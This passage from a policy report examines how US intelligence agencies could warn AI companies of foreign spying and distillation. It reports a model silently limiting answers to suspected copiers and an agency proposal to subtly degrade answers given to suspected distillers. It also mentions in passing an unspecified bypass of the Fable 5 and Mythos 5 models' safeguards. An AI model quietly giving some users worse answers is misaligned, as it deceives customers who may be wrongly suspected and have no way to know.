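The second recommendation was to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen data less valuable. The Next Web notes that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected could receive worse answers and have no way to know, though the agencies do suggest informing legitimate researchers. Anthropic had apologized for a similar measure on June 11, three months before the government's recommendation. According to Ferren in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, the apology came after users learned that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had been silently limiting its answers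 to people suspected of trying to copy it.

Altering the answers may not work well either. If Chinese companies already test the answers for countermeasures, as the agencies say, they will throw away the obviously bad ones and switch to another account. The changes have to be subtle enough to pass those tests but harmful enough to spoil the training. Blocking the account is simpler and fairer to the customer, who can appeal, but the distiller then knows to try another route.

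The third recommendation was for AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see. This follows from the combined lists and could be the most effective of the three. If Anthropic gave OpenAI the payment details used for a group of fraudulent accounts, OpenAI could check its own customers for the same details. But companies may hesitate because the 2015 information-sharing law might not protect them from privacy or antitrust claims when they exchange information about distillation.

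The advisory came late for the companies whose models Chinese developers had already distilled, about seven months after those companies' own public reports and more than a year and a half after DeepSeek released R1. Some of the activity it described was more recent, including Moonshot's use of Fable 5 and Z.AI's extraction of billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The NSA may also have given the companies details privately before September. If it didn't, their staff probably learned more from the description of how the campaigns were connected than from the news that they existed.

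The advisory may also have been meant to support sanctions. The Next Web suggested that such documents tend to appear shortly before governments discuss imposing them. A formal accusation is useful in making that case even if the victims already know most of the facts.

### The December 8 statement

In its December statement, the NSA said it was working with AI companies to "collectively defend" against foreign threats to their models, research and people while also advancing research that helps national security, Lotz reported.

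The NSA seems to have issued its statement more to answer critics than to warn anyone. It began by denying that it was slowing down technology, two days after Reuters reported that the agency was considering limits on AI companies' cryptography research (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). In *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) noted that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that work.

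The statement's warning is about as specific as a general threat briefing. It doesn't identify a foreign service, a target or a method. A security chief could use it to persuade the rest of the company to take spies seriously, which has some value so soon after the Nvidia affair, but not to decide whom to watch or which account to check.

The reference to "people" goes beyond the center's web page, which defines AI security in terms of data, models and computer systems. The FBI usually handles spies who approach employees inside the United States, but the NSA might be the first to know, since it could intercept a foreign officer discussing an engineer at an AI company. It would then have to get the engineer's name to the FBI quickly, and the FBI would have to decide whether a warning would harm its investigation. The statement contains nothing about how the two agencies would do this, or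 whether they ever have.

No public account appears to describe the NSA or its AI Security Center warning a particular AI company about a particular hacker or spy. Such warnings may still have happened, since both the NSA and the company would have reasons to keep them secret. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of public accounts, because the NSA has published an account of its warning to military cargo carriers without naming them. An AI company would be harder to disguise, since there are only a few at the frontier and readers would try to guess which one it was. The NSA could make guessing harder by waiting until a case was old, or by reporting only how many warnings it gave AI companies in a year and how many led to action.

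## What would an intelligence liaison inside an AI company add, and what could go wrong?

An intelligence officer working inside an AI company could warn its engineers about a foreign threat and help them check whether it had reached their network. Two presidents have promised AI companies more intelligence about foreign spies, but neither appears to have publicly ordered an agency to post an officer to one. Agencies could instead deliver warnings from their own offices, which would cost less and give the government less access to the company.

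### What two presidents promised

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that directed agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information necessary to keep their inventions secure", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024).

The memorandum's section on foreign spies is vaguer. As reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), it promises companies "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. It gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities to help agencies spot threats to American AI, and 180 days to identify weak points in the AI supply chain. Both tasks could have led to more warnings, but the section set no deadline for telling a company that it was a target. A classified annex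 may have gone further.

President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies through the AI Security Center. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vetting staff, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

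The memorandum is the closest thing to an official plan for intelligence liaison with AI companies, and it is broad enough to allow an officer on site. But it doesn't require the partnerships to include threat intelligence (they "may"), and companies can't enforce it in court. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, so the deadline was October 3. The NSA's December statement suggests that some partnerships exist, but the agencies don't appear to have published the terms.

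The two memoranda also give intelligence agencies different priorities. In his, Biden asked them to look harder for foreign spying on American AI. In the public part of his, Trump tells them to prioritize foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States. Analysts who study a Chinese model may learn how capable it is but not who is trying to steal an American one.

### A sharing center for AI

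In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI. Electricity and other industries already have such centers, whose members exchange threat information with each other and the government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI center would be the first for a technology rather than an industry.

In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that agencies were still exchanging a draft memo on setting up the AI info-sharing center and that there was no timeline. He called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel the need to build a rival group. CISA doesn't appear to have announced an opening since.

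IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center for sharing threat information, suggests in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new center for AI may be unnecessary. Using an existing center would be quicker and cheaper, and ordinary hackers attack AI companies in much the same way as other technology companies. A separate center is easier to justify for problems specific to AI, such as distillation.

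The White House set up a different group in July 2026, in which AI developers and companies that run essential services share software flaws found by advanced AI systems, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could help a hospital fix its software before hackers attack, but the group's stated purpose doesn't include telling an AI company that a spy is after its research.

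### Plans from outside the government

Hersman wants a standing "AI Threat Fusion Center" where officials and companies could exchange classified information. She worries mainly that foreign governments will misuse AI to develop biological and other weapons. She argues in War on the Rocks that Trump's memorandum concentrates on cyber threats and still relies on ad hoc arrangements. The center would need secure facilities and staff with clearances, which officials and companies could also use to share warnings about theft.

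*After Mythos*, a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would make ODNI the government's central point for information about AI risks. ODNI could notice when the NSA and the FBI each had half of the information needed for a warning, but someone else would probably have to call the company.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* recommends that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would extend the government's threat intelligence sharing to them. The designation does not guarantee that a company will be warned, since phone companies had it and some still learned about Salt Typhoon from a newspaper.

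In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, the research organization RAND found that companies would probably need national security agencies' help to keep out the most capable states. RAND later outlined four ways to improve AI companies' security: enforceable government standards, a program that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation backed by government intelligence and expertise. Liaison fits the last most naturally but could support any of them. It can't replace them, because a company that can't detect someone copying its weights can do little with a warning that someone plans to steal them.

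AI companies have asked for help too. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to create classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies and to speed up security clearances for the industry's staff. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House that June, would have the AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The playbook would contain general advice rather than warnings of impending attacks.

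Some of these plans assume that companies will readily share what they know. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government already faced hurdles (CNAS, 2025).

### One warning, four arrangements

An AI company could have a named contact at an agency, join a shared center, send staff to work at an agency, or host an intelligence officer in its offices. The differences are easiest to see in a single case.

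Suppose Halden Optics, the invented parts maker, supplies networking equipment to Ostrel, an invented AI company. On Monday morning, the NSA learns that the hackers inside Halden have hidden malicious code in a software update that Halden will send to customers on Thursday. The code would help the hackers copy Ostrel's model weights. Before telling Ostrel, the NSA has to approve naming an American company and make sure the warning won't expose its source.

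| Arrangement | When Ostrel hears | What it hears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact at the NSA | Tuesday noon | "Don't install Halden's update" | Part of one officer's time |
| Shared center | Wednesday morning | "Delay updates for optical parts" | A permanent staff, shared among members |
| Ostrel engineer at the NSA | Monday evening | Halden's name and which machines to check first | A senior engineer and a security clearance |
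| NSA officer at Ostrel | Monday evening | The same, with help on site | An officer and a secure room for each company |

The times are made up, but there are practical reasons for the order. The named contact gets a routine approval by Tuesday noon and phones Ostrel's security chief. This works only if the contact knows that Ostrel buys from Halden. If the intercepted message doesn't mention Ostrel, the contact may have no reason to call.

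The shared center has many readers, so the NSA removes Halden's name, partly to avoid ruining the company before anyone has confirmed the attack. Without the name, Ostrel must hold up updates from all four of its optical parts suppliers. But the notice also reaches three other AI companies that use Halden's equipment, none of which the NSA knew about.

The Ostrel engineer posted to the NSA reads the report on Monday and recognizes the equipment. The engineer explains that it connects the machines that hold the weights, so the NSA treats the case as urgent and approves a warning that evening. Until then, the engineer can't tell anyone at Ostrel.

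Arranging such a posting can take much longer than the crisis lasts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures are inadequate for bringing in outside AI experts at short notice. Ostrel would therefore have to send its engineer long before it needed the warning. The NSA has reportedly hosted Anthropic engineers already, but to help with the agency's own cyber operations.

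The officer at Ostrel can also explain the urgency on Monday, and is more useful once the warning arrives. The officer sits with the engineers, learns from them that Ostrel installed another Halden update in May, and asks the NSA whether the hackers tampered with that one too. A phone contact could ask the same question, but might not hear about the May update unless someone at Ostrel thought to mention it.

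Ostrel could get much of the same benefit more cheaply by giving its NSA contact a list of the suppliers whose products touch the weights. The contact could then spot Halden's name on Monday and request urgent approval. Ostrel and the contact could also agree in advance on a few phrases that the contact may use at once, such as "hold all updates from this supplier until Friday". An officer on site makes more sense for a company that faces frequent attacks by foreign governments and would need help investigating them.

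Whichever arrangement Ostrel chooses, someone also has to warn Halden. If Ostrel emails Halden to ask what is wrong with the update, the hackers may read the message. The NSA or FBI should phone Halden at about the same time, preferably reaching someone who doesn't rely on the contractor's stolen password.

### When the agency asks for something back

A liaison who discusses threats with a company every week can also pass on government requests. In late 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause some of their research after the companies told the agency about their progress.

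VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were advancing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

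Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and let the agency see important discoveries first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

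On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, but the denial didn't settle whether it had asked for a pause. According to The Straits Times, the agency said its collaboration meant that companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". A pause in one field needn't slow AI as a whole, so the denial and the reports can both be true. But if Reuters' sources are right, the statement was misleading about cryptography.

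There is a good case for the request, because encryption protects bank payments and private messages, and organizations need time to replace weak encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it. The companies' reports also helped other people. On December 2, the NSA and technology firms warned the public that some encryption was weaker than experts had believed, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger methods.

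Critics doubt that a pause can keep the knowledge from foreign governments. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. Those estimates cover AI models in general, so China may be further behind in cryptography, or ahead.

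If theft was the main worry, the NSA could have told the companies who was likely to try it and helped them guard the research. That wouldn't have stopped customers from using the models to find the same weaknesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted such use separately.

Companies may share less with a liaison program if they lose months of research by sharing. An officer on site would make this worse, because the officer might hear about a discovery over lunch before the company had decided whether to report it. VandeHei compares the NSA's private scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he also praises the cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking".

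Agencies could reduce the pressure by having someone other than the liaison officer make such requests. A senior official should make each request in writing, with a reason and an end date. Even then, a company may find it hard to refuse an agency that helps decide how the company can release its next model. The written record would at least let Congress or a court see later what the agency asked for.

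### Customer, adviser and adversary

The government's dispute with Anthropic is a harder test of whether liaison can survive a conflict. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A CNAS commentary (2026) accused Anthropic of overreaching by seeking limits beyond those in the law. It also argued that each side lacked knowledge the other had: AI companies don't understand classified threat intelligence, and the government doesn't understand the unusual ways AI fails. These gaps are an argument for liaison.

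Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

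The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, then allowed them back on June 30. According to Hersman and Lawfare, Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow way around the models' safeguards, and that many openly available models had the same vulnerability. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

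An NSA officer at Anthropic that summer would have belonged to a department that was fighting the company in court. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably have told staff to say as little as possible to the officer, even about a suspicious login that the NSA could have explained.

However, contact that both sides find useful can survive a bad relationship between their leaders, at least for a while. The specialists evidently kept talking. VandeHei dates the private conversations about encryption to the summer, and the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon's designation was still in effect.

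Trump's memorandum partly addresses this problem. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, including for "threat intelligence sharing". Keeping warnings out of contracts would be safer, because a company's access to them wouldn't depend on an exception. A foreign government that stole Anthropic's weights would harm the United States whether or not the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic.

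### Foreign staff and customers

AI companies employ experts from around the world, and most noncitizens can't get a security clearance. One of Reuters' sources said that under the NSA's proposed cryptography rules, the government could classify some foreign researchers' work and then forbid them to read it. A liaison that relied on classified briefings would have a similar but smaller problem, since the engineer who best understood a threatened system might not be allowed to hear about the threat.

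Trump's memorandum also lists help with "personnel vetting". Supporters can fairly argue that a company cannot check whether a job applicant appears in foreign intelligence reports. But if vetting came to mean avoiding people from certain countries, it would drive away researchers whom American companies need. Biden's memorandum treated attracting skilled foreigners as a national security priority in itself. An agency can support both vetting and recruitment by acting on evidence about a particular person and giving companies unclassified instructions that any engineer can follow.

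Customers abroad may worry that an American intelligence officer could read what they type into a chatbot. The government already has legal ways to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, so keeping the officer out wouldn't remove that risk. But having an officer inside the company would make informal requests easier. An officer who asks a friendly engineer to take a quick look at a customer's account may get information that would otherwise require a court order.

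A company could prevent much of this by giving the officer no access to customer data and sending every request for that data to its lawyers. It could also publish the number of requests it receives each year. Customers would have to trust the company to enforce these rules, but they already trust it with their data.

### Which company hears first?

A warning is valuable to a business as well as to national security. If the NSA warned Ostrel about the malicious update but didn't warn a competitor that used the same equipment, the competitor could lose its research while Ostrel kept its own. The NSA has said that it wants only a few AI partners, and placing an officer in each would increase those companies' advantage over everyone else.

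The agency doesn't have enough experts to help every company, so it can reasonably start with those that foreign spies are most interested in. But it could still warn the others. Once it had approved the message about Halden, it could send it within the hour to every AI company that used the equipment. A shared center would be good at distributing such warnings, though its version would be less detailed.

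Posting people between companies and agencies creates another imbalance. Ostrel's engineer at the NSA might read a report about an attack on a rival and learn what the rival was building. An NSA officer who had worked at two AI companies would know the secrets of both. Agencies could keep reports about competitors away from company staff and bar officers from moving directly between companies, though that would leave them with fewer experienced people to post.

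Having too many government contacts can also be a problem. An AI company may already deal with the AI Security Center, CAISI, the FBI and the White House's coordination group, and the planned sharing center would add another. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". Phone companies complained during Salt Typhoon that several agencies called them about the same intrusion. An AI company that had just learned its model weights were at risk would need one person to call who has the authority to get answers from the rest of the government.
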